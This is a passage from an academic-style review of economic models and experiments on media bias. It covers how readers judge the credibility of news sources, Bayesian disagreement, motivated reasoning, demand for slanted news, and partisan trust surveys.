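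In the long run, 76% of studies find no harm. Ann expected this percentage if the vaccine was safe, so she becomes almost certain that it is. The percentage fits neither of Beth's figures, so she can only conclude that the studies are uninformative, and she returns to her prior of two-thirds that the vaccine is safe. If the percentage had been 24%, Ann would have become almost certain that the vaccine was unsafe, while Beth would still have been two-thirds sure that it was safe.

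Each of them expected from the start to learn the truth and expected the other not to. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that one can always construct an arbitrarily small doubt of this kind that leaves people substantially apart. The example needs both the doubt and the different expectations. Whether a small doubt causes lasting disagreement also depends on its shape. Disagreement can persist if the probability a person gives to surprising percentages falls off slowly, but it fades if that probability falls off as fast as in a bell curve.

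Surprising evidence can change a person's mind about its source even when it supports a claim she finds likely. In one of the paper's examples, a university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles there would help a candidate for promotion, but two thousand would make the president doubt the journal.

The result describes what happens with endless data, and its effect can take a long time to appear. After a few hundred studies, Beth could not tell 74% from 76%, so both women would be almost certain that the vaccine was safe. If exactly 76% of studies found no harm, she would need about 11,000 of them before she found her suspicion that they were worthless as likely as her original view. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that people with very small doubts can agree closely for a long time before they disagree.

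Beth would reach that point sooner if the doubts were larger. If the two women expected 80% and 70%, to within 2.5 points, and each thought there was a 20% chance that the studies were worthless, it would take about 140 studies, with 80% of them finding no harm. So the model can explain disagreements that arise from ordinary amounts of evidence, but only between people who already differ noticeably about how good the evidence is.

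### Counting one report twice

Ann and Beth make no mistakes in their reasoning, but Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Distrust in experts and the origins of disagreement*, suppose that people mistakenly use an expert's statement twice. A person first uses the statement to revise her judgment of the expert's credibility. She then interprets the same statement as though she had held the revised judgment all along.

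A reader can reasonably use one report to judge both the source and the claim. The bypass reader does this, and she weighs the report by the reputation the newspaper had before she read it. The mistake is to weigh the report by the newspaper's reputation after that same report has changed it.

Suppose an expert is equally likely to be credible, meaning right 90% of the time, or worthless, meaning right half the time. A reader is 70% sure that R is true. If the expert says R, the reader correctly raises her probability that he is credible from 50% to 57%, because a credible expert would say R with probability 0.66 and a worthless one with probability 0.50.

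To judge the claim, she should treat him as an expert with a 50% reputation, whose average accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Her belief in R would then rise to

(0.7 × 0.70) / (0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30) ≈ 0.84

If she counts the report twice, she starts from 57%, which makes his average accuracy about 0.73, and her belief rises to 0.86. The error also works in reverse:

| | He says R | He says L |
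|---|---|---|
| His reputation after one count | 57% | 40% |
| Her belief in R, counting once | 84% | 50% |
| Her belief in R, counting twice | 86% | 54% |

These errors are small, but they can determine whether a report brings people's beliefs closer together. Suppose a second reader is only 30% sure of R, 40 percentage points below the first, and both hear the expert say R. If they count the report once, the gap shrinks to 34 points, but if they count it twice, it grows to 41.

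Cheng and Hsiaw also find that the order in which people meet experts affects what they end up believing. In a simplified case, a reader with no opinion hears one expert say R and then an equally reputable expert say L. She judges each expert only when she first hears him. The first leaves her 70% sure of R and his reputation unchanged, since she had no view to compare him with. The second contradicts her new view, so she marks him down and then discounts what he said. She ends up 54% sure of R. Someone who heard them in the opposite order would end up 54% sure of L, and would trust the expert who said L more than the one who said R. Counting each report once would have left both readers at 50%, with equal respect for the two experts.

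### What each mechanism needs

Each of these models needs something that Gentzkow and Shapiro's does not, and they differ in how they would respond if the truth always came out at once:

| Model | What it needs that the 2006 model does not | If the truth always came out at once |
|---|---|---|
| Prendergast | An employer who pays for agreement to get effort, and a worker who can guess her opinion | She could pay for accuracy, and he would have no reason to agree |
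| Brandenburger and Polak | A manager whose pay depends on the share price before the results are in | The price would follow the result, and he would use his own evidence |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen | Evidence that comes in degrees, or a prior stronger than the expert's average accuracy | The problem would remain, since their model already assumes this |
| Hörner and Onuchic, for pandering to disappear | A choice between two speakers, and a listener who favours the less expected claim in a tie | She would recognise the expert without any special rule |
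| Acemoglu and colleagues | Two people with different expectations about the evidence, and some doubt about what it means | They would agree about the claim |
| Cheng and Hsiaw | A mistake in reasoning, counting one report twice | Readers would know the answer but could still misjudge the expert |

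## Experiments on readers: inference about accuracy or preference for agreement

People may think well of a source that agrees with them because they infer that it is accurate, because they enjoy the agreement, or because they misread the evidence. Experiments can help distinguish these explanations, because researchers can control what people know about a source and pay them for accurate answers. The most famous experiment, however, is consistent with all three.

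### Higher marks for welcome results

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied how people judge research on the death penalty. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each of the 48 read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not. The students then rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8.

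Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points above the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points below. The pattern held when Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points.

A Bayesian who wanted only the truth would also rate the studies differently. Suppose an opponent of the death penalty is 80% sure that it does not deter murder. She thinks half of all studies are sound, meaning right 90% of the time, and the rest are right 50% of the time.

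- A sound study finds no deterrence with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a worthless one with probability 0.50. After reading that there is no deterrence, she thinks the study is 0.74 / 1.24, or about 60%, likely to be sound.
- A sound study finds deterrence with probability 0.26, and a worthless one with probability 0.50. After reading that there is deterrence, she thinks the study is 0.26 / 0.76, or about 34%, likely to be sound.

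A supporter equally sure of the opposite view would arrive at the reverse of these figures. The two would disagree about both studies even if neither enjoyed being agreed with or made a mistake.

Lord and colleagues argued instead that people accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them and judge them weaker. It makes sense to check a surprising claim more carefully than an expected one. But a reader who looks for flaws mainly on one side will find them mainly there, and should allow for this when comparing the two sides.

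In a later experiment, reported in *Biases in Information Selection and Processing*, people saw optimistic and pessimistic headlines about the pandemic, said which articles they would prefer to read, and then received one at random. Pessimists tended to prefer pessimistic articles, and people who received an article they had not preferred rated it less reliable. Because the articles were assigned at random, people's skill at picking the better article cannot explain the ratings. But the result still doesn't separate inference about accuracy from a preference for agreement, since a pessimist has an honest reason to doubt an optimistic article.

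The students in 1979 also reported that reading the two studies had strengthened their views, by 1.5 points among supporters and 1.7 among opponents. The Bayesian in the example would have ended with the same view she started with, because one study would take her from 80% to 90% sure and the other would bring her back to 80%. This polarisation therefore looks like better evidence of bias than the ratings do.

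Guess and Coppock doubt that the students' views polarised. The students judged how far their own views had moved, and no replication that compared people's views before and after reading has found polarisation. The original experiment also had no comparison group that read a different mix of studies. Guess and Coppock instead randomly varied how many studies people read on each side. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by 0.24. People with extreme views moved in the same directions, though their response to findings of deterrence was too small to distinguish from zero. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation occurs but is infrequent.

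Guess and Coppock point out that people can rate a study as poor and still learn from it, as the bypass reader did with an unwelcome report.

### What the reader knows and the experimenter does not

Even genuine polarisation would not prove bias, because the two sides may know different things about the evidence. Suppose that a supporter and an opponent are each 70% sure of their own view, and that both studies would look 75% accurate to an outsider. The opponent knows that states often restore the death penalty after an unusual run of murders. The murder rate would probably have fallen anyway, so she thinks the study that found deterrence is only 55% accurate. Her odds against deterrence become

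(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.75 / 0.25) × (0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 5.7

which makes her 85% sure. The supporter knows that states with many murders are more likely to have the death penalty in the first place, which makes it look useless when researchers compare neighbouring states. He discounts the other study by the same amount and becomes 85% sure of the opposite view. Each has reasoned correctly from what he or she knows. If they told each other about the flaws, they would both give the two studies equal and very little weight, and return to 70%.

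Lord and colleagues guarded against a simpler version of this problem. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method was paired with which result. A flaw that weakened a method regardless of its result would therefore average out across the students. But the opponent's knowledge gives reason to doubt only findings of deterrence, and the supporter's only findings of no deterrence, so varying the pairing would not average out their objections.

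People who follow a debate may well hear more about the flaws in the other side's evidence than about those in their own side's. An experimenter who sees only their ratings could then mistake this knowledge for bias. To avoid that mistake, she needs messages whose plausibility does not depend on anything the reader knows.

### Messages that tell a Bayesian nothing about the source

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to write such messages. He wanted to detect *motivated reasoning*, in which a person's wish to believe something distorts how she weighs the evidence. One of his questions gave the American murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. The procedure had four steps:

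1. The participant gave her median guess, the number she thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.
2. A computer chose one of two sources at random. True News always told the truth, and Fake News never did.
3. The source told her that the answer was greater than her guess, or that it was less. She did not know which source had sent the message.
4. She stated the probability that the message came from True News, and had a better chance of a $10 bonus if she judged well.

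Suppose her guess is 50 and she receives the message "greater". True News would send this message if the answer were above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50. She thinks each case has probability 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a Bayesian would not change her opinion of the source. The same is true if the message is "less".

The experiment has to ask for her median. If she had been 70% sure that the answer was above 50, "greater" would have been more than twice as likely to come from True News as from Fake News, and she would have been right to trust it more. When she gives her median, she can't make this inference, because her guess already reflects whatever she knows about crime.

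A Republican may still like to hear that murders rose under Obama, and a Democrat may like to hear that they fell. Thaler represents this by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

log odds of True News = prior log odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × (appeal of the message)

Here the appeal of the message is how much more she would like it to be true than false, and φ is how much that appeal sways her. For a Bayesian, φ is zero. The design makes the log likelihood ratio zero, so any difference between welcome and unwelcome messages should come from the last term.

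Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk. Of the 987 participants who passed his attention checks, he analysed the 897 who preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, they thought messages that favoured their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that went against it (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics and wider among stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A second experiment a year later confirmed the main results.

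This is strong evidence that people's wishes affect whom they trust, over and above what they already believe. The habit Rabin and Schrag describe, of misreading evidence to fit a prior, cannot explain the result, because both messages fit the participant's prior equally well.

They also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6.0 points, on political topics but not on neutral ones. Thaler's explanation is that the same wishes had already distorted their guesses. Someone who likes to think that crime is rising will tend to guess too high. True News then tells her that the answer is lower than her guess, while Fake News tells her that it is higher, which is false but fits what she likes to think.

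Half the participants could revise their guesses after seeing the message. They more often followed messages that favoured their party, but the difference almost disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much they trusted each message. This makes it less likely that participants were just using their ratings to express support for their party, because a Bayesian who only wanted to make a political statement would have done so in her first guess and had no reason to move that guess further.

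A small error in participants' first guesses could also produce this result. Suppose that seeing the message makes a participant think again, and she realises she is 54.5% sure that the answer lies on her party's side of her guess. If she began with no opinion about the source, Bayes' rule would have her trust the welcome message at 54.5% and the unwelcome one at 45.5%, a gap of about 9 points. Private knowledge that she remembered only after guessing would again look like bias. But this would explain the results only if people's first guesses erred systematically against their own parties. Thaler also found that participants spent almost the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, about 14.6 and 14.8 seconds, so they don't seem to have thought harder about one kind.

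Alternatively, some people may have taken "Fake News" to mean a source hostile to their party. They would then be right to trust any message that favoured their party, and they should also have revised their guesses more after welcome messages than after unwelcome ones they trusted equally. Thaler found no sign of this, but he says his data are too imprecise to rule out that some people thought this way.

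The experiment cannot show how much motivated reasoning matters compared with inference, because it was designed so that inference alone would give participants no reason to trust one message more than the other. A Bayesian who was 70% sure of their party's side and began with no opinion about the source would have given the welcome message a 70% chance of being true and the unwelcome one a 30% chance. That 40-point gap is more than four times the one Thaler found.

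### Choosing between advisers with known biases

*How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants could earn $10 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew how many of the urn's 20 balls were green and how many were orange. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerised advisers, knowing exactly how often each would say "green" or "orange" for a ball of either colour. They therefore had no need to infer an adviser's accuracy from its agreement with them, and little reason to want the ball to be one colour rather than the other.

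Suppose that 14 of the balls are green, so the participant is 70% sure of green. In some rounds the advisers could make false reports. One always recognised a green ball but mistook 30% of orange balls for green, and the other did the reverse. In other rounds the advisers never made a false report but sometimes said nothing. One identified 70% of green balls and 30% of orange ones, and the other did the reverse. A participant who made the best use of her adviser could expect to be right this often:

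| What the advisers may do wrong | Adviser biased towards green | Adviser biased towards orange |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false report | 91% | 79% |
| Say nothing | 79% | 91% |

When advisers may make false reports, the like-minded one is better, because its mistakes all concern orange balls, which are rarer. It even beats a neutral adviser that is wrong 15% of the time on either colour. When advisers can withhold reports but not falsify them, the adviser with the opposite leaning is better. It readily reports orange balls, so when it is silent the ball is usually green, which is what the participant would have guessed anyway. Similarly, a voter who knew that newspapers left facts out but never invented them could learn a lot from a newspaper hostile to her party, because if it reported no scandal, there probably wasn't one.

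In the 2018 working paper, Charness and colleagues report results from 344 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They chose the better adviser 64% of the time when advisers could make false reports, but only 52% of the time when advisers could stay silent. In control rounds, where one adviser was clearly more informative, people chose that adviser 89% of the time, so they understood the task. Compared with guessing without advice, people who chose the better adviser improved about seven times as much as those who chose the worse one.

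Most participants followed a consistent rule. As many always chose the adviser biased towards the likelier colour as always chose the better adviser, and about half as many always chose the adviser biased the other way. When Charness and colleagues assigned advisers to some participants, those following each type of rule guessed better with the better adviser. Participants who followed a poor rule could therefore use good advice, but did not recognise in advance which adviser would give it. Many participants explained their rule thoughtfully and believed it was a good strategy. Those who did worse on tests of reasoning were more likely to follow a poor rule.

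So a person may choose a like-minded source because she is wrong about which source will be useful, even when she gets no pleasure from agreement and knows how accurate each source is. The experiment does not show how often this happens with real news, where people care about the answers. But it does mean that choosing like-minded sources is weak evidence of a taste for agreement, even when people know everything about the sources.

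### Demand for a slanted newsletter

Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, measured demand for a real newspaper, the *Boston Herald*. Only 3% of their participants had read it in the previous year, so most could not have known much about it. The researchers first described a report by the Congressional Budget Office, the non-partisan agency that estimates the effects of proposed American laws. The agency predicted that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty, which supported the Democrats' position, and cost 1.4 million jobs, which supported the Republicans'.

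The *Herald* had published one article that gave only the job losses and another that gave both figures. Half of the participants learned about the first article and half about the second. All could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter with the *Herald*'s main stories on economic policy. A second experiment used the newspaper's coverage of a Republican healthcare plan, where one article gave only the figure that suited Democrats. The two experiments involved about 5,000 people who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump.

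If readers care only about accuracy, fewer should sign up after learning of slanted coverage, whichever side it favours. If they care only about confirmation, more should sign up when the slant favours their side. The next table compares people who learned of a slanted article with those who learned of the balanced one. Perceived accuracy is in standard deviations, and sign-ups are in percentage points.

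| Voters | Slant | Change in perceived accuracy | Change in sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | To the right | −0.90 | −8.6 |
| Biden | To the left | −0.72 | −2.6 |
| Trump | To the right | −0.17 | +0.5 |
| Trump | To the left | −0.54 | −5.2 |

Between 16% and 19% of people signed up after learning that coverage was balanced, so a fall of 8.6 points cuts sign-ups almost in half. Both groups were less likely to sign up when they learned that coverage was slanted against their own side, but neither showed a clear change when the slant was in their favour.

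Chopra and colleagues conclude that readers want both accuracy and confirmation. They estimate that accuracy has a weight of 0.41 in people's decisions and confirmation a weight of 0.59, with a standard error of 0.11, so the two may well matter equally. Among Biden voters without a college degree, the estimated weight on confirmation was about ten times the weight on accuracy.

The evidence that readers prefer agreement comes mostly from Biden voters. They thought left-wing slant reduced the newsletter's accuracy a lot, almost as much as right-wing slant did. If sign-ups had fallen in proportion to perceived accuracy, left-wing slant would have reduced them by about 6.9 points. They actually fell by 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.2. Something other than perceived accuracy seems to have kept these readers interested.

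Trump voters' responses are harder to interpret. They thought right-wing slant barely reduced accuracy, which Chopra and colleagues note is consistent with Gentzkow and Shapiro's mechanism. By the same calculation, this small perceived loss of accuracy should have lowered demand by about 1.6 points, and the data are too imprecise to distinguish that from the small rise in the table. Their response to left-wing slant is also uncertain, because it is statistically significant at the 5% level only after adjusting for differences between participants, such as age and income.

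Another explanation is delegation, in which readers want an outlet to select the facts that matter most to them. Chopra and colleagues asked 388 other people why the *Herald* had reported as it did. Among those who had learned of slanted coverage, 54% mentioned political bias and only 2% gave a reason that fitted delegation. But people cannot always explain their motives, and Chopra and colleagues accept that delegation may play some part.

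People rated the newsletter's accuracy after deciding whether to sign up, so they may have adjusted their ratings to justify the decision. The researchers therefore collected beliefs from a separate group of 1,910 people, and using those beliefs changed the study's estimates little.

### Articles with and without the outlet's name

The polling company Gallup and the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, had participants read recent articles from Vox, the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, Fox News and Breitbart News. They told only some participants which outlet had published each article. According to News Co/Lab's *How media brands affect people’s trust in news* (2018), average trust was about 3.2 out of 5 without the names and 3.1 with them.

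This difference is small because larger shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. When Democrats could see the outlets' names, they rated liberal outlets higher and conservative outlets lower. Republicans did the reverse. The articles were the same, so the names must have changed the ratings.

When a reader sees an outlet's name, she can draw on what she remembers of its past reporting and how she judges it. If she has concluded over many years that Fox News is accurate, she should give its next article more credit than an anonymous one. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's terms, she is using the outlet's reputation. But she would also give the article more credit if she just liked being on the same side as the outlet. The experiment can measure how much an outlet's reputation raises or lowers the credit she gives an article, but not whether she formed her opinion of the outlet through inference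 or taste.

A related Gallup experiment, summarised by the Benton Institute, suggests that people are more likely to give biased ratings if they habitually use more extreme sources, meaning those political moderates choose least often. In the 2025 model, people with more biased reasoning choose more slanted sources, which would produce this pattern. Reading extreme sources could also make people more biased.

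### When the truth comes out

People in these experiments never learned the truth between reports, so the experiments do not test the 2006 model's central claim that agreeing with readers helps a source less when they can verify its reports.

The closest test here concerned people's beliefs about themselves. *People only pay attention to new information when they want to* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants formed beliefs about whether they belonged to a high-IQ or low-IQ group and shared those beliefs with others. They gave more weight to others' beliefs when these supported what they wanted to think, which made their own beliefs more biased, especially in the low-IQ group. Halfway through, the researchers gave them an unbiased piece of information about which group they were in, which was highly effective at removing the bias.

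So even people who want to believe something may accept clear evidence against it from a source they have no reason to doubt. This suggests that verification could limit the effects of a preference for agreement as well as those of mistaken inference. But the participants were correcting a belief about themselves, and the experiment does not show whether they then thought better of the people who had contradicted them.

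Outside checks on news may be less effective. In a related 2022 experiment, Chopra and colleagues added a fact-checking service to a newsletter and found that this does not necessarily make people's choice of news less partisan. If readers avoided the other side's outlets only because they doubted the outlets' accuracy, a trusted check should have made those outlets more attractive. The result suggests that readers prefer news that agrees with them, unless they also doubted the fact-checkers, as they might in the 2025 model.

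A more direct test would ask people to rate a source that had contradicted them, then show a random half that the source was right. With the numbers from the bypass example, readers who expected honest reporting would give a newspaper that reported L a rating of 0.25 if they never learned the truth, and 0.35 if they learned that L was correct. Readers who marked it down only because they disliked the report would have no such reason to change their rating.

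## Evidence from news markets and surveys of trust

News markets offer a rougher test of whether checking keeps sources honest, because readers can check some stories within a day but can never check others. If outlets slant to look accurate, they should slant less on subjects that readers can check and in places where rivals can expose them. Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for both patterns in a 2005 working paper, mostly using data that other researchers had collected for other purposes.

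### Forecasts that readers can check

The working paper cites studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which weather forecasters were well calibrated, meaning that when they gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 20% of the time. Slanting forecasts toward what people expect would make them less well calibrated. Suppose people expect a dry month, and a forecaster says 40% on days when her evidence makes rain 60% likely, to avoid sounding foolish. It would then rain on about 60% of the days when she said 40%.

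The forecasters conveyed how strong their evidence was, which experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory can't credibly do. But the evaluator in that theory judges a single statement, while the public sees hundreds of forecasts and can compare the stated chances with what happened.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also tested sports predictions, because even readers who like good news may want accurate weather forecasts. They estimated how often the *New York Times* sports editor picked each team in American football games from 1994 to 2000, allowing for the betting odds and which team was playing at home. The editor picked the Giants more often than average and the Jets less often, and showed no overall favouritism towards the two New York teams. Six *Boston Globe* writers, in data from 1983 to 1994, favoured the local team, the Patriots, somewhat more than average, but the Patriots weren't the team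 they favoured most.

These results fit the reputation account better than the explanation that readers simply like good news. However, they come from only two newspapers, and a newspaper can predict a defeat while still covering the local team favorably in the rest of its sports pages. A stronger test would compare the same writers' picks with their opinions on questions that game results can't settle, such as whether the team has a good coach. The reputation account predicts more slant in the opinions than in the picks.

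Research on stock analysts comes closer to that comparison, since some companies' earnings are easier to predict than others'. A 2001 study cited in the working paper found that analysts were more over-optimistic about small companies and companies with volatile earnings. Its author thought they were trying to please managers who could give them private information. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that errors are harder to detect when earnings are volatile, so a false forecast does less damage to an analyst's reputation. Other studies found that the bias shrinks as the earnings announcement approaches. This is consistent with their explanation, but the bias could also shrink because analysts know more by then and have less room for optimism.

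### Rival television stations

The working paper's main test of competition uses local television news from the 30 days before the 2000 presidential election. The data cover 74 stations in 58 of the 60 largest American markets. For each station, Gentzkow and Shapiro added up the seconds for which viewers heard George W. Bush and Al Gore speak, and calculated

unequal treatment = (Bush's share of the speaking time − 1/2)²

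The measure is 0 if the candidates had equal time, 0.01 if they split it 60 to 40, and 0.25 if only one of them spoke. Gentzkow and Shapiro averaged it over the stations in each market. They squared each station's figure before averaging, so a station that favoured Bush could not cancel out one that favoured Gore.

Each additional station with local news was associated with a fall of 0.0057 in this measure (standard error 0.0025), or about a third of a standard deviation. A fall of that size would change a 60–40 split of time between the candidates to about 57–43. After controlling for region, population and income, the estimated fall was 0.0062 (standard error 0.0031).

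Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts this correlation, but several other things could produce it, including chance in how stations fill their time. Suppose a station broadcasts ten clips of equal length and tosses a coin to choose the candidate for each. It has no slant, but its expected score is 0.025 because ten tosses rarely divide evenly. With thirteen clips, the expected score is 0.019, a drop as large as the estimated effect of an extra station. Stations in crowded markets could therefore look fairer just because they covered the election more. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that their result holds when they control for average speaking time in each market, which makes this explanation less likely.

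A more serious problem is that the data do not show any station exposing another's false report, which is how rivals reduce slant in the model. A station that gives Bush 60% of the time has not reported anything false, and few viewers would learn of the imbalance by changing channels. Large markets may also have more politically mixed audiences, and in the model an outlet with an evenly divided audience has no reason to take sides, even without rivals.

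The measure also does not show which candidate got more time. The model predicts slant towards the local audience, so Bush should have had more than half the time in Republican markets and less than half in Democratic ones. But a station that gave extra time to the candidate its viewers disliked would get the same score as one that equally favoured the candidate they liked.

The result still fits poorly with Mullainathan and Shleifer's taste account, in which competition leaves slant unchanged or increases it. But slant increases in their account because newspapers adopt more widely separated positions to avoid a price war, and local television is free to watch. Their account therefore gives little reason to expect more slant in this market, though it doesn't explain why there would be less.

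The working paper's other evidence on competition is weaker. When militants in Iraq beheaded an American civilian in 2004, most Lebanese newspapers reported it and Syrian newspapers ignored it. Gentzkow and Shapiro point to Lebanon's more competitive press, but the Syrian state owned all the country's newspapers, so censorship explains the silence at least as well.

### Newspapers' language and their readers' politics

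In the 2000 election, Bush won almost 60% of the two-party vote in the poorest quarter of American states and almost 90% of the newspaper endorsements there. In the richest quarter, he won just over 40% of the vote and less than 55% of the endorsements. Newspapers tended to lean the way their readers did. This is limited evidence for the model, though, because endorsements are openly opinion and the model is about news.

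*What Drives Media Slant* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measures slant in news reporting by comparing the language of 433 American daily newspapers with that of politicians. In 2005, Republicans in Congress called the federal tax on the property of people who have died the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats called it the "death tax" 35 times and the "estate tax" 195 times. That year the *Washington Post*, which most people consider the more liberal of the capital's two newspapers, used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax". The *Washington Times* used "estate tax" 1.3 times as often as "death tax".

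A computer searched the record of Congress for phrases that one party used much more than the other and kept 1,000 of them. Gentzkow and Shapiro then estimated how the use of each phrase varied with a politician's constituency, measured by Bush's share of its vote in 2004. Suppose "death tax" made up 0.2% of these phrases in the speech of members whose constituencies gave Bush 40% of the vote, and 0.6% where he won 60%. A newspaper in which it made up 0.3% would score 45%, because a member from a 45% constituency would be expected to use the phrase that often. The full index combines all 1,000 phrases:

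slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

Here f is the phrase's share of all the newspaper's uses of the 1,000 phrases. The line a + b × (Bush's vote share) gives the phrase's expected share in a politician's speech. Phrases whose use changes more steeply with politics have a larger b and get more weight.

The index is crude. It has no neutral point, so it can only place newspapers to the left or right of one another. Its Republican phrases include "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry", the Nashville country music show, so a newspaper can look Republican because of the local news it covers. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the index to politicians, whose constituencies they knew, only 37% of the variation reflected real differences. They take this as a guide to newspapers too, which would imply that about 63% of the variation in measured slant is noise.

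Even so, the index follows readers' politics. In a market where Bush's vote share was 10 percentage points higher, the newspaper typically scored 1.5 points higher. Readers' politics explained nearly 20% of the variation in measured slant, or about half the real variation if the estimate of noise is right. Within states, readers' politics explained 22% and ownership only about 4%, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Newspapers with the same owner tended to have similar slant, but this similarity almost disappeared once Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for the state and its readers' politics. Political donations by owners and executives didn't predict slant either.

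Most of the influence between newspapers and their readers' politics seems to run from readers to newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this with church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which predicts how people vote but which a newspaper's slant is unlikely to have changed. They found that slant had about the same relation to the voting differences that went with church attendance as to voting differences generally.

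They also measured demand directly, using the circulation of 290 newspapers by postal district. Within the same market, newspapers with a more Republican slant sold relatively better in districts whose residents gave a larger share of their political donations to Republicans. They estimated that a typical newspaper would lose about 18% of its circulation (standard error 10 points) if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant.

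On average, newspapers were close to the most profitable political position. Puglisi and Snyder (2015) counted about 18,500 Google results for "US media" with "liberal bias" and only about 2,000 with "conservative bias", but the average newspaper was slightly to the right of the most profitable position, scoring 47.3% on the index compared with 46.0%. These scores don't measure whether the reporting was fair, but they make it unlikely that journalists or owners moved newspapers far from what readers wanted to buy.

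This evidence fits inference, taste and delegation equally well. Gentzkow and Shapiro's demand model assumes only that readers prefer a newspaper close to their own politics, whatever the reason.

Evenly divided markets might distinguish the two accounts. In the 2006 model, a newspaper stays honest when its readers lean only slightly to one side, provided they sometimes learn the truth. Slant should therefore hardly change across markets near an even split, and grow as markets become more one-sided. If readers instead like having their views confirmed, a newspaper would adjust its slant to even a small shift in their average opinion. Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a straight line to their data, and the index is so noisy that a flat stretch in the middle would be hard to see.

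The study also provides little evidence on whether rivals keep each other honest, because only a handful of its newspapers had a competitor in the same city. The finding that owners' politics matter little doesn't show that a company could buy every newspaper in a town without making the news less reliable.

### Whom partisans trust

Surveys have long found that people trust the outlets that share their politics. In a 2002 survey reported in the working paper, nearly 30% of people who called themselves conservative believed all or most of what Fox News said, compared with less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% among conservatives and over 35% among liberals.

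The division is just as plain in recent data. *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 9,482 American adults by the non-partisan Pew Research Center. The survey asked people which of 30 news sources they had heard of, which of those they generally trusted, and which of the remainder they distrusted. Counting people who leaned towards each party as members of it, 58% of Democrats trusted CNN and 14% distrusted it, while 21% of Republicans trusted it and 58% distrusted it. Among Republicans, 56% trusted Fox News, while 64% of Democrats distrusted it.

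These answers cannot separate inference from taste, and some people may simply have been supporting their side.

Many people do not follow the outlets they distrust. Only 18% of Democrats regularly got news from Fox, so at least 46% of Democrats distrusted it without being regular viewers. Similarly, at least 38% of Republicans distrusted CNN without being regular viewers. Some of these people may have watched in the past and stopped. Others must be relying on clips, friends or what politicians say about the outlet. In the 2006 and 2025 models, readers judge an outlet by its own reports, so neither model covers people who distrust an outlet they have hardly seen.

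Pew Research Center (2025) found that people who trust national news organisations in general are more likely than others to trust most of the 30 sources individually.

The exceptions, outlets that both parties trust, are more informative. According to the Associated Press (2025), only two of the 30 sources had more trust than distrust in both parties, the business publications *Forbes* and the *Wall Street Journal*. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2025* (2025), a poll covering 52 sources, also found that Democrats and Republicans agreed about financial news but disagreed about most other outlets. The Weather Channel was also among the few outlets that both parties rated highly, according to a summary of the poll by the radio station 660 AM The Answer, *Which news sources do Americans trust the most and least in 2025* (2025).

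Readers can check weather forecasts and much financial news quickly, so these are roughly the subjects on which the 2006 model predicts little slant and a reputation that depends on being right. But slant could also be low there for other reasons. Weather forecasts give partisan readers no political views to confirm, and investors may want accuracy because they have money at stake. A better test would use a subject that readers can soon check and on which the parties hope for different answers, such as next month's unemployment rate under a president whom one party supports.

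Gentzkow and Shapiro also tried to address the problem that an outlet may have created the opinions its audience uses to judge it. They used a 2002 Gallup poll of predominantly Muslim countries that asked whether each of five positive descriptions, such as "has good analyses", applied to CNN. More religious people tended to have a lower opinion of the United States. Watching CNN might change that opinion, but it was unlikely to change how important religion was to a person. On average, respondents said that 10% of the five descriptions applied to CNN. This share was about 3 percentage points lower among people who ranked religion first among five things in their lives than among similar people who ranked it last.

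This suggests that people's prior opinions affected how they judged CNN, though religious viewers may also have watched it less or seen different programmes. The finding cannot show whether these viewers doubted CNN's accuracy or disliked its message.

### What partisans open, rate and share

How much people read an outlet can differ from how much they trust it. On the NewsLens platform, partisans opened nearly as many adversarial articles as sympathetic ones, but their ratings favored the sympathetic ones much more strongly. In the months around the 2020 election, Gallup/Knight Foundation showed 1,550 users the same randomly chosen articles from 11 outlets and hid the outlets' names from some users. Users who could see the names rated sympathetic outlets 1.37 stars higher than adversarial ones on a five-star scale. When the names were hidden, the gap was 0.51 stars.

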